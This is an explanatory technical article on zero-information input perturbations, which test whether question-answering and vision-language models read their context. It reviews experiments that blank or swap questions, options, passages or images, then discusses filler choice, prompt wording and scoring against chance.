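# Zero-information input perturbations: testing whether question-answering models read their context

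## What the tests remove and what they expect

A zero-information input perturbation replaces one part of a test item with something that gives no information about the right answer. Researchers apply these changes to question-answering models, which take a question, usually with some supporting material, and return an answer. Researchers usually evaluate these models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report a single percentage. That percentage doesn't show which parts of the input the model needed. A tester can learn something about this by blanking one part, such as the question, and running the same model on the same items again. If the score barely changes, the model was getting most of its answers from something other than the question.

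The name comes from *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (2020), a short study by Shah, Gupta and Roth at the University of Pennsylvania. They credit Kaushik and Lipton with similar experiments two years earlier, which hid parts of the input in reading-comprehension datasets. The 2020 study added a list of how a sound model should respond to such changes and tested one of the strongest models of the time against it.

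### The parts of an item

Most of this work uses multiple-choice questions, since nobody has to argue about the marking. An item has a question, a set of options and often a context, meaning the passage, retrieved text, document or image that comes with the question. Here is an invented one:

> Context: The ferry to the island sails on Mondays and Thursdays. Ilse caught the first sailing of the week. Jonas overslept and took the next one.
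>
> Question: On which day did Jonas cross to the island?
>
> Options: (A) Monday (B) Tuesday (C) Thursday (D) Saturday

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model picks the right option. Full accuracy is that share when the model gets the whole input, and ablated accuracy is the share on the same items after the tester has made one part of the input uninformative.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from uninformed guessing. For an item with *k* options it is 1/*k*, so 25% for the ferry item and 12.5% for an item with eight options. Where the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/*k* over all the items. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) computes it exactly for six video benchmarks and reports it beside every score. It is 37.3% for QBench-Video, whose questions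 have between two and four options, and 12.8% for Video-MME v2. An ablated accuracy of 38% would therefore be about chance on QBench-Video but about three times chance on Video-MME v2.

In the ferry item, a careful reader without the context cannot tell when Jonas crossed and would be right no more than 25% of the time. With the context but not the question, the reader still cannot determine the answer, because the question could be about Jonas or Ilse. But the passage names only two sailing days, so the reader could rule out Tuesday and Saturday and guess right half the time, 25 percentage points above chance.

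### Three expectations

Shah and colleagues wrote down three expectations, and each has a check that goes with it.

The *sanity expectation* is that a model "should perform poorly given trivially insufficient input." To test this, the sanity check removes something the answer depends on and measures whether performance drops.

The *reading expectation* is that a model should "only choose an answer that is supported by the provided context", so it should do poorly when the context is uninformative. The reading check removes the context.

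The *monotonicity expectation* concerns the options. Accuracy should not drop when somebody changes a wrong option so that it becomes "even less likely to be correct". If (D) in the ferry item changes from Saturday to "a sandwich", nobody who had picked Thursday has acquired a reason to leave it. The monotonicity check makes a change of this sort and looks for a fall that shouldn't happen. (Shah and colleagues turned one wrong option into a copy of the question, and their model's accuracy dropped sharply on every dataset.)

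The study sets no threshold for "poorly". The natural one is chance level, since a model with no useful information should do only as well as a guesser. A model that writes free text can also pass the reading check by saying that the input does not allow an answer. The 2020 model could only choose among options, so it could pass only by scoring low.

Shah and colleagues regard monotonicity and sanity as "necessary axioms" but don't argue for this at length. A simple argument is that both hold however one defines the task of answering multiple-choice questions. Making a wrong answer worse gives no evidence against the right one, and a model cannot base its choice on information that is in neither its input nor its knowledge.

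The reading expectation differs in that it depends on how one defines the task, as the researchers acknowledge. Under another definition they describe, a model should use the context when there is one and its own knowledge when there isn't. They prefer the stricter definition, which requires the model to rely on the text it is given, because they think this is a better measure of language understanding and because it compares models with different amounts of stored knowledge more fairly.

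The choice of definition hardly matters for the ferry item, because nobody has stored knowledge about Jonas, but it can determine whether a model passes on a school science question. One item from the New York Regents exams asks which form of energy a vibrating rubber band produces (chemical, light, electrical or sound). A pupil answers "sound" from memory. A model that gives the same answer with a blank context fails the reading check as Shah and colleagues define it, but behaves correctly under the alternative definition. Testers therefore need to state which task they had in mind when they report a reading-check score.

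### How the model scores an option

The experiment used the large version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a further layer can use. The model does not write answers, but *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced it, describes how to use the model for multiple-choice questions. The method joins each option to the question and the passage, runs each resulting sequence through the model separately, and converts each into a score.

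Shah and colleagues followed the same scheme. Write *q* for the question, $O_i$ for the *i*-th option and $C_i$ for the context that goes with that option. The model takes the sequence context, question, option, with separator marks between the parts and a special marker in front. The vector at that front marker, $h(C_i, q, O_i)$, then goes through a linear layer that produces one number, and a softmax turns the *k* numbers into probabilities:

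$$s_i = w \cdot h(C_i, q, O_i) + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Training raises the probability of the correct option (the loss is $-\log p$ for that option). At test time, the model picks the option with the highest $p_i$.

The model scores "Thursday" from a sequence in which "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Saturday" do not appear as options. It compares the options only in the softmax, where each is a single number. Its preference for one option must therefore come from a difference between that option's triple of context, question and option text and the triples of the other options.

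### The datasets and the three removals

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains almost 28,000 passages and almost 98,000 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has one passage and four answer options.

For *QASC*, Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write eight-option school science questions that take two separate facts to answer. The questions come without a passage, so a system has to search a corpus of 17 million sentences and retrieve whatever looks useful.

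Shah and colleagues use the name ARISTO for a pool of science exam questions without diagrams, taken from a project at the Allen Institute for AI. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes the project. The pool combines the Regents exams with two other collections, ARC and OpenBookQA. Here too, the context is whatever a search engine finds. Almost every question has four options, and Clark and colleagues give a random-guessing score of 25.02% for the Regents and ARC questions.

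Shah and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa model per dataset. They trained the QASC and ARISTO models on RACE first, as those datasets' creators had recommended. They then measured accuracy on the development sets (4,887 questions for RACE and 926 for QASC). With its inputs intact, the RACE model scored 84.8%, which is comparable to the 83.2% that *RoBERTa* reported on the RACE test set.

The researchers then blanked one part of the input at a time. The no-question setting removes the question from all of an item's sequences, the no-option setting removes the text of every option, and the no-context setting removes every option's context. A single special symbol replaces the removed text. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_roberta*, this symbol stood at the beginning of sequences during RoBERTa's pre-training, so it has no bearing on an item's content.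 The model had been trained on complete items, and the researchers did not retrain it for these runs.

| Dataset | Options | Chance level | Full input | No question | No option | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 4 | 25 | 84.8 | 62.8 | not run | 49.1 |
| ARISTO | 4 (nearly all) | about 25 | 78.3 | 55.3 | 46.8 | 63.8 |
| QASC | 8 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 34.3 | 50.2 | 55.8 |

The chance levels were added for this report. Shah and colleagues printed only arrows showing whether a high or low number is desirable. On QASC, the score of 34.3% is nearly three times the 12.5% expected from guessing, with about 318 correct answers out of 926 instead of 116. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, since a guesser would score within about two points of 12.5% on 926 eight-option questions 95% of the time. Without the chance column, 34.3% could easily be mistaken for the one respectable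 result in the table.

The model fails the sanity check wherever Shah and colleagues ran it, and fails the reading check on all three datasets. They think the model learned to use artifacts, which are unwanted patterns in the datasets that predict the answer without the skill being tested. They allow that the model's stored knowledge may contribute to the no-context scores, but think artifacts are a more likely explanation.

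That explanation is probably right for some of the remaining accuracy, but it is hard to believe for all of it, for reasons that differ from column to column.

Removing the question from a RACE item leaves the model with the passage and four options. In some items, the options make the missing question obvious. Lai and colleagues give an example that asks for the best title of a passage on eating sensibly during holidays. The options are four titles, including "How to avoid weight gain over holidays", so removing the question loses almost nothing, and the model still has to read the passage to choose correctly. How much of the 62.8% comes from items like this is unknown, but the input was plainly not "trivially insufficient" for every item, and chance is too low a target when only the question is removed.

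The score on RACE without the passage is more troubling. The questions are about particular stories, yet the model still got about 2,400 of 4,887 right, twice the share expected from guessing. General knowledge explains a small part of that score. Lai and colleagues' sample item is a story about the invention of the postage stamp, and a person with some general knowledge could answer two of its five questions (where the first stamp was made, and who had the idea) without the story. The other three depend on what a girl called Alice knew about a letter, or on the story's complaint about high postage, so a right answer without the passage has to come from luck or from something in the wording of the options.

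On ARISTO, removing the context lowers the score from 78.3 to 63.8, the smallest drop in the table. Pupils answer these exam questions without a text, so the no-context score is weak evidence of artifacts, and under the alternative definition of the task it would not count as a failure. QASC is similar in this respect. Khot and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier language model, reached 63.3% on a four-option version of their questions after fine-tuning, without any retrieved sentences. They then expanded each question to eight options, including the right one, and selected wrong options that BERT models mistook for the right answer. RoBERTa scored 55.8% without context on this harder version.

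### Why RACE has no no-option score

One cell in the table is empty, and the reason for it turns out to bear on the cells next to it.

With the options blanked, the RACE sequence for each option consists of the passage, the question and a meaningless symbol. The four sequences are therefore identical, so the model gives them identical scores and the softmax returns 0.25 for each. Shah and colleagues left this setting out because no option scores highest.

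A model that takes all the options in one prompt and replies with a letter can still be tested after the removal, since it can always produce some letter. Piercy and colleagues ran nearly this test on their six video benchmarks with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They hid the question and options, left the video, and told the model to reply with a single letter. The scores were close to chance on every benchmark, as they should be, ranging from 12.4% against a chance level of 12.8% on Video-MME v2 to 37.7% against 37.3% on QBench-Video. The widest gap was on Perception Test, where the model scored 29.1% against a chance level of 31.6%. Such a run is a useful control, but it can only detect a preference for certain letters, and only in a benchmark where the right answers also favour certain letters.

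Shah and colleagues did run the no-option setting on QASC and ARISTO, and got 50.2% and 46.8%. As with RACE, the question and the symbol that replaces the option are the same in all of an item's sequences, but here the context $C_i$ can differ. All of the accuracy above chance in this setting, nearly 38 points on QASC and about 22 on ARISTO, therefore comes from the retrieved text.

### What the search engine had already looked up

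The retrieved text could carry that much because the search looked for sentences in which the question and an option occur together. For ARISTO, the context is up to ten of the best sentences from a component that Clark and colleagues call the IR (information retrieval) solver. For each option, this component sends the question *plus that option* to a search engine. A top sentence counts only if it shares at least one substantial word with the question and at least one with the option.

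This search can answer many of the questions by itself. Clark and colleagues also tested the IR solver alone, having it pick the option whose best sentence gets the highest search score. It scored 66.6% on the eighth-grade Regents questions and 74.5% on the easier part of ARC, but only 41.2% on the twelfth-grade exam. The harder part of ARC, by design, contains only questions it gets wrong. The search results therefore give a strong hint on some questions and no hint or a misleading one on others. RoBERTa sees the retrieved sentences but not their search scores. Even so, a set of sentences that fits the question well will often look different from a set retrieved for an implausible option.

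QASC uses a more elaborate search with the same components. Khot and colleagues first retrieve the 20 best sentences for a query that combines the question and an option. For each of these, they run a second search for sentences that share at least one word with the part of the query the first sentence didn't cover and at least one with what the first sentence added. They discard pairs that contain no word from the question or the option, then keep the best-scoring sentences from the remaining pairs.

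In one of their own examples, the question is what can trigger an immune response, and the right option is "transplanted organs". The first search is likely to find a sentence saying that whatever triggers an immune response is an antigen. "Antigen" is new and "transplanted organs" is still uncovered, so the second search looks for the two together and can find a sentence saying that the cells of transplanted organs carry antigens. Both sentences go into the context for that option. Blanking the option therefore leaves "transplanted organs" in the context, along with the chain of reasoning, and blanking the question leaves "trigger an immune response" there. The search does not always succeed this well, but on the original crowd-sourced questions it found both of the facts behind a question 44.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a single search.

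Shah and colleagues took their contexts from these two methods, and blanking the question or the options did not change the contexts. Their "no option" test in practice measured whether the model can tell which set of search results suits the question, so a high score does not show that the model is behaving unreasonably.

The no-question column has the same leak, but its size is harder to estimate because the answer options remain in the input and may contain cues of their own. For comparison, Clark and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa model on the answer options alone, with no question or retrieved text, and it scored 37.1% over all their test questions. (A separate model trained and tested on only part of each input is called a partial-input baseline.) Shah and colleagues' model scored 55.3% on ARISTO with the question blanked and the retrieved text left in.

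The leak may not account for the whole 18-point difference, even though Clark and colleagues' model had been trained to exploit the options, which should have helped it. Some of the difference may come from OpenBookQA, which is in the ARISTO pool but not in the Regents and ARC test sets. Khot and colleagues single out OpenBookQA as a dataset where the options can give the answer away.

For QASC, Khot and colleagues tried to prevent cues in the options by using correct answers to other questions as wrong options. A simple program that picks the option least like the rest still got 22.4% on the development set, ten points over chance. RoBERTa with the question blanked got 34.3%. The twelve-point difference could come from leakage or from subtler cues that the simple program missed, and neither study separates the two.

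The no-context column doesn't have this problem. The search engine uses the question and option as its query, so the context it retrieves contains information about them, but they contain nothing taken from the context. Blanking the context therefore removes all of the retrieved text. Any doubts about the reading check on QASC and ARISTO concern stored knowledge and cues in the wording.

In the no-question setting, a simple way to fix the leak is to blank the context along with the question. This leaves a choices-only run, the setting in which *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tests twelve language models, which have to infer the right answer from the options alone. A tester who wants to keep some context could instead repeat the search with only the option as the query, so that the question doesn't affect the retrieved text.

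The no-option setting has no such remedy, at least with a model that scores each option in a separate sequence. Searching with the question alone, as Clark and colleagues did to save computing time in a different experiment, would give every option the same context. With the options blank, all the sequences would then be identical, so the test would be impossible for the same reason as on RACE.

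## How to make an input uninformative

Shah and colleagues trained their models on complete items and then blanked parts of the test items. A tester could instead train a new model on items with parts removed, or keep the trained model and replace part of a test item with the corresponding part of another item.

A tester can test whether a model needs the passage in the ferry item in three ways. *Retraining* means training and testing a model without any passages and counting its right answers. *Withholding* means giving a model trained on full items the question about Jonas with no passage. *Swapping* means giving that same model the question with a passage about beekeeping.

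### What each design can answer

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) compares the three designs for tasks whose input has two parts.

Retraining produces a partial-input baseline, which tests the dataset. If a model trained and tested only on questions and options beats chance, they contain patterns that predict the answers. A model trained on full items may not use those patterns, since it had better evidence available and may have learned to use it.

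Withholding tests the finished model, which is usually the one people want to know about. But Elazar and colleagues object that the reduced input differs from everything in the training data. The tester therefore can't tell whether the model's response comes from the missing information or from the oddness of the input.

Swapping avoids much of this problem, because each part is real material of the usual kind and only the pairing is wrong. Elazar and colleagues use it in their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which measures how often the model's prediction changes. The swapped pair must have a different right answer from the original, so they checked 50 pairs by hand from each of ten datasets. The condition held for every pair in six datasets and for 92% in the worst one, VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs. A question there about the colour of a person's shoes can still fit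 a swapped photograph, because many photographs include shoes.

Their datasets also have a label that fits a mismatched pair, such as "no answer" or "neutral". The ferry item has no such option, so none of the four days is right when it is paired with the beekeeping passage, and a tester could only check whether the model's choice changed.

### An early case of retraining

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, which Shah and colleagues credit as a forerunner, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) built corrupted copies of several datasets and trained models on them. They wanted to keep each model's design unchanged, so a corrupted item had to have the same format as a real one.

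Assigning questions to passages at random, while leaving each passage with its own answer, makes the question uninformative. Randomising the passage makes the passage uninformative. If the model has to pick its answer out of the passage, a random passage wouldn't contain the answer, so the candidate answers are scattered through random gibberish.

Making an input uninformative can have different effects on different datasets, such as these four. bAbI has 20 sets of questions generated from templates, with a vocabulary of 150 words. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a book and asks which of ten candidates is missing from the next sentence, so chance accuracy is 10%. CNN asks for a name missing from a summary of a news article and replaces all names with anonymous labels. In SQuAD, the model answers by selecting a stretch of the passage.

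| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, task 18 | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| bAbI, task 20 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
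| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

(The rows for verbs and prepositions come from a weaker type of model than the rows for names and common nouns.)

The passage-only models reached at least 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. On the Children's Book Test, a model with no usable story did slightly better on verbs and prepositions than one that had the story. This makes sense for prepositions, since the surrounding sentence is usually enough to identify the missing one. Kaushik and Lipton judge CNN and SQuAD to be better constructed, and suggest that the anonymous labels in CNN may have stopped models from learning facts about particular people and places.

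The 0.6% for SQuAD is somewhat suspect, though. The random passage in that run contained the answers to all the questions about the original passage, in random order, with random words between them. If there were five such answers, a model that could identify them and picked one at random would score 20%. A score of 0.6% suggests that the model couldn't find the answers at all, so the low score may be partly due to the gibberish rather than the dataset.

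A retrained model's score doesn't measure how much of the original model's accuracy came from the input that was kept. On bAbI task 3, a model retrained on only the passage got 60%, while the model trained on the full input got 39%. The passage-only model had learned something that the full-input model hadn't.

Some researchers still use retraining. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, to find out how much the questions and options reveal about the answers. But only the developer can retrain a large commercial model from scratch, so most tests of such models withhold or swap the input instead.

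### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument against withholding comes from image classification. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour value. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the ordinary photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

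The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task. A tester who had only the 0.5% result would have concluded that the other nine tenths were indispensable. Hooker and colleagues conclude more generally that a replacement value is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way. An average-coloured pixel looks neutral to a person, but thousands of them scattered over a photograph form a new pattern for a classifier that wasn't trained on such images.

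The same effect appears in a toy problem with 16 input numbers, only four of which matter. When the useless numbers were removed first, accuracy still dropped fairly quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed flat until all twelve were gone.

This objection counts mainly against models that *pass* the sanity check, since a sufficiently strange input can lower accuracy whether or not the model needed the missing part. Strangeness alone is a much less plausible explanation for RoBERTa scoring so far above chance on RACE with the question blanked. However the model processed the odd symbol, something in the rest of the input led it to the right answers.

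A high score on a strange input needs careful interpretation. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) deleted words from questions one at a time for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. For BERT, SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.3, and the most common result was an empty question. People given these shortened questions found the exact answer 32% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the full questions.

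BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases, so a tester can't rely on low confidence to detect that an input has disrupted the model. Longpre and colleagues also found no evidence that such fragments merely reflect quirks of one dataset. Fragments made with a model trained on one dataset worked fairly well for models trained on others, so they may contain a real signal that people can't recognize.

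Retraining answers the objection, but Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is not the one they set out to examine. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still rates their method among the more defensible ones, and notes that every measurement needs a full training run. To test whether a particular trained model reads its context, it is better to choose a filler that disturbs the model as little as possible and to check how much disturbance remains.

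### What the fillers leave behind

A filler is whatever replaces the removed part of the input. It matters whether the filler still reveals the answer, whether anything like it occurred in training, and whether the model has a way to decline to answer. The last depends mostly on the instructions, but the filler determines what the model could sensibly say when it declines.

| Filler | What may still leak | Did it occur in training? | A sensible refusal |
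|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | References to the missing part elsewhere in the prompt | Often for plain text, seldom for questions about an image | "Nothing is attached" |
| Empty marker | Very little | The marker yes, but not usually in this place | "The passage is empty" |
| Mask tokens | The length of the removed text, with one mask per word | In some models' pre-training, a few at a time | "The passage is hidden" |
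| Random text | Any answers planted in it, and the length | Hardly ever | "The passage is nonsense" |
| Blank or noise image | Nothing if it covers everything, a lot if it doesn't | Rarely | "The image is blank" |
| Unrelated passage or image | Now and then an answer that happens to fit | The parts yes, the pairing no | "This is about something else" |

Models such as RoBERTa learned language by predicting words hidden behind a special mask token. A mask therefore prompts them to predict the missing word, which is awkward in a test where the missing text is supposed to stay missing. A passage made up entirely of masks is also very different from the pre-training text, where most of the words around a mask were visible.

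Deleting the input looks like the cleanest choice where it is possible, but some models can't run without an image. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares the answers of many vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with and without the image. In the run without images, most models got only the question and options. Eight models required an image, so they got a uniform mid-grey one of the original size. Their scores are not strictly comparable with the rest, because a grey image is a different input from no image.

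A picture can also be replaced inside the model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) fills the slots for the picture's vectors with zeros, repeated spaces or line breaks, or random vectors. It also tries plain black and plain white images. A tester limited to a model's public interface can use only the plain images, or perhaps leave the picture out.

Removing only part of an input is the easiest way to leak the answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. When they deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the vectors that represent the picture inside the model, two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy. They point out that the part of the model that produces these vectors may already have mixed information from all over the picture, so the remaining vectors can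 still contain the deleted content. They got similar results when they blacked out part of the photograph or mixed random noise into all of it before the model processed it. When they removed the whole image, accuracy fell close to chance.

The colour of a blank image seems to matter less. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 500 questions with four kinds of uninformative image. The model answered as though nothing was wrong in 72.6% of cases with a black image, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with noise and 74.6% with grey. These differences are within sampling error.

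### How much the filler can change the result

Choosing between no image, a blank image and a wrong image matters far more. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use words like "mine" and "yours". Each item shows a boy and a girl at a table, and the model chooses one of four sentences, such as "I prefer yours", so chance accuracy is 25%. As a control, the researchers withheld the right picture from seven models in three ways.

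| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 63.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7 | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1 | 42.2 | 48.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 34.4 | 27.3 | 21.1 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.0 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3 | 7.0 | 31.2 |

GPT-4o gets most of these items right when the image is deleted, but scores at chance when the image is replaced with an unrelated one. A tester's conclusion about how much the model relies on the image therefore depends on which method they use. They can't correct for the filler by subtracting a fixed amount, because the order reverses for Llama-4-Scout, which did best with the unrelated image.

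In the main version of this task, the prompt already states who is speaking, who is looking at the object and who owns it. If the girl is speaking, the boy is looking and the object belongs to the girl, the right sentence is "You prefer mine". A careful reader would get every item right without a picture, so GPT-4o's fall to 26.6% can't be due to lost information. More likely, the unrelated picture interfered because it doesn't match the scene the prompt describes. Dong and colleagues take the drops in these runs to confirm that visual information contributes to the models' performance. The unrelated-image run is weak evidence for that, because a misleading picture could lower the score of a model that gained nothing from the right one.

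Guessing would score 25%, so a model with 0% in the table is doing something other than guessing. It may be declining to answer, replying in the wrong format or making the same wrong choice every time, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast, for models that choose a driving action from a picture of the road. When a grey rectangle replaced the picture, the small model SmolVLM chose the same action as before 90.3% of the time, but with no image it did so 9.7% of the time. The grey-rectangle result alone would suggest that SmolVLM hardly uses the picture of the road, while the no-image result would suggest that it depends on the picture almost completely. The study concludes that the presence of an image matters far more to SmolVLM than its content. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its action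 on 39.6% of frames whether the image was blank, noisy or absent.

### Filling in the missing picture

Ahmed and colleagues offer a two-step explanation for why a model would answer a question about a picture it doesn't have, but they prove only the first step.

In this setting, every training example pairs a question with an image that the question is about. The training loss measures how well the model predicts the answers to those examples, so it doesn't depend on what the model would do with a missing or mismatched image. Two models could make the same predictions on every training example, and therefore have the same loss, but behave very differently when the image is removed.

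The second step is a supposition about what a model does in that gap. Write *q* for the question, *a* for an answer, *v* for an image and ∅ for a missing one. Let $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ be how likely each image is for this question, going by the training data. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages its answers over the likely images:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv \approx p(a \mid q, v^{\star})$$

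Here $v^{\star}$ is the most likely image. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, it dominates the average, and the model answers roughly as if it had been given that image.

Suppose the question is what colour the bus is, and 70% of the buses in comparable training photographs were red. Without a photograph, the model answers "red". If the test photographs resemble the training ones, it is right 70% of the time, and it may well describe a red bus too. Asadi and colleagues found many such descriptions of missing images. When they asked about the tissue on a microscope slide without attaching the image, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

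The account fits such cases, but accuracy scores can't confirm it. Averaging the answers over the likely images gives the probability of each answer given the question alone, so a model that had learned that the answer to "what colour is the bus?" is usually "red", without considering any image, would score the same.

The first step also doesn't fully apply to real systems. Large vision-language models learn from a great deal of text without images, and many have been trained on when to refuse, so a missing image isn't entirely outside their training. The formula also uses one symbol for a missing image, but SmolVLM responded very differently to a grey rectangle than to no image.

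A model can pass a test that uses one filler and fail a test that uses another, as one of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments shows. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary items plus black images for which the correct response was to decline to answer. Afterwards, the model never gave an unsupported answer about a black image. When it was given a wrong image from the same field, such as one chest X-ray in place of another, it still gave an unsupported answer 91.6% of the time.

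### Whether to tell the model

A tester who deletes the image also has to decide what to do with the instructions. Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of handling them with GPT-5.1. In the silent version, they still told the model to answer from the image and select exactly one option, but supplied no image. In the announced version, they added that the image "has been removed for this question", and told the model to make its best guess from its knowledge and write down its reason.

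With silent removal, GPT-5.1 got the following results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Right without the image | Ablated accuracy | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | microscopy | 456 of 1,042 | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | medicine | 877 of 2,000 | 43.9 | 65.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 30 academic subjects | 829 of 1,730 | 47.9 | 76.0 |

Announcing the removal lowered the score on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the version without the announcement scored higher in 23 subjects, the version with it scored higher in five, and they tied in two. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

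Asadi and colleagues think the two prompts put the model into different modes. In their view, a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the text, while a model that proceeds as if the image were there also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. They warn that researchers who look for questions answerable without the image by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

The warning holds even if this explanation is wrong. The explanation is less certain because the added sentences, besides announcing the removal, include instructions to rely on the model's knowledge and to justify its choice, and either instruction could change the answers. A cleaner comparison would add only the announcement and test more than one model.

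Other parts of the prompt can also leak information. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests the name helped the model recall something about the test. They also found that a line like "Number of attachments: 1" made models far more likely to describe an image that wasn't there. A tester who removes the image but leaves that line in gives the model false information, which is a different test from removing information.

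The instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer" makes marking easier, but a model that follows it can't pass the reading check by declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of a similar instruction, which told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and give only the option letter where there were options. The rate of unsupported answers about black images rose from 72.4% to 99.8%.

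Models may not choose "unknown" even when it is offered as an answer. Lan and colleagues added this option to their questions. Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B never chose it when there was no image, but chose it 78% and 81% of the time when the image was three-quarters noise, even though some of the picture was still there. LLaVA-7B never chose it under any condition.

With an unrelated image, it is debatable what counts as declining to answer, because a model may correctly describe the wrong picture without remarking that it doesn't fit the question. Ahmed and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two ways. When they counted every confident reply as a failure, the model failed on 79.2% of items with a wrong image from the same field and 70.6% with one from another field. When they excused replies that described the supplied picture, the rates were 37.2% and 24.6%. For black images, the two methods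 gave almost the same rate, 72.6% and 72.4%, because a black image contains nothing to describe.

### A procedure for choosing a filler

1. Decide whether the question is about the dataset or about a finished model. For the dataset, train a new model and use the same filler in training and in the test. For a finished model, withhold or swap.

2. Search the rest of the input for traces of the part to be removed. Retrieved text, file names, captions, attachment counts and the name of the benchmark can all contain some. Remove the whole part, since a quarter of a photograph may be enough to answer the question.

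3. Settle the instructions before choosing the filler, and keep them the same in the full run and the ablated run. To find out how much a benchmark gives away, remove the part silently and require an answer. To find out whether a model notices that its context is missing, allow it to decline in both runs.

4. Pick two fillers that are odd in different ways. For text, an empty passage and a passage from another item make a good pair. For images, use deletion if the model permits it, and an unrelated image. A black image can stand in for deletion where the model must have a picture, but a second plain colour adds little.

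5. Try each filler where it should do no harm. Take items that the model can answer from the remaining text alone, such as a sum written out in the question, and add the filler to them. If accuracy falls on these items, the filler is disrupting the model, and a fall on the real test items can't be put down to missing information alone.

6. Run about a hundred real items with both fillers and read the replies. Look for empty replies in particular. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' runs with a cap on the length of the output, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without an image, but also for 38.4% of those with one, so the blanks can't all have been refusals.

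7. If the two fillers give similar scores, use either for the full run. If they don't, run both on all the items and report both scores, with the exact filler and the full wording of the prompt.

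## How to score the ablated runs

A tester should compare the ablated accuracy with the chance level, not with zero, since guesses are sometimes right. Zero is the right baseline only if the tester scores items in pairs. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of charts and tables that share a question but have different answers, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Without the images, the two requests are identical, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will answer both the same way and can't get both right. Two vision-language models, Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B, scored exactly zero on these pairs without the images.

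### Scores below chance

A model can reliably score below chance only if it has some information about which answer is right, so such a score is not an especially good pass. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes the same principle in symptom validity tests, which psychologists use to detect people who pretend not to know.

Shah and colleagues report below-chance scores from a model they retrained on items with parts blanked or exchanged. On RACE, it scored 20.6% without the passage and 12.4% without the question. Random guessing on 4,887 questions would score within about 1.2 points of 25% in 95% of trials. Discarding the option this model picks without the question and choosing at random among the other three would beat chance, with 29.2% accuracy.

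Their published training steps suggest a cause. The steps blank or swap the question only for correct options, then relabel those options as wrong. A model could therefore learn that an option that looks right is wrong whenever the question is missing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because similar training on QASC produced 12.3% accuracy without the question, almost exactly chance.

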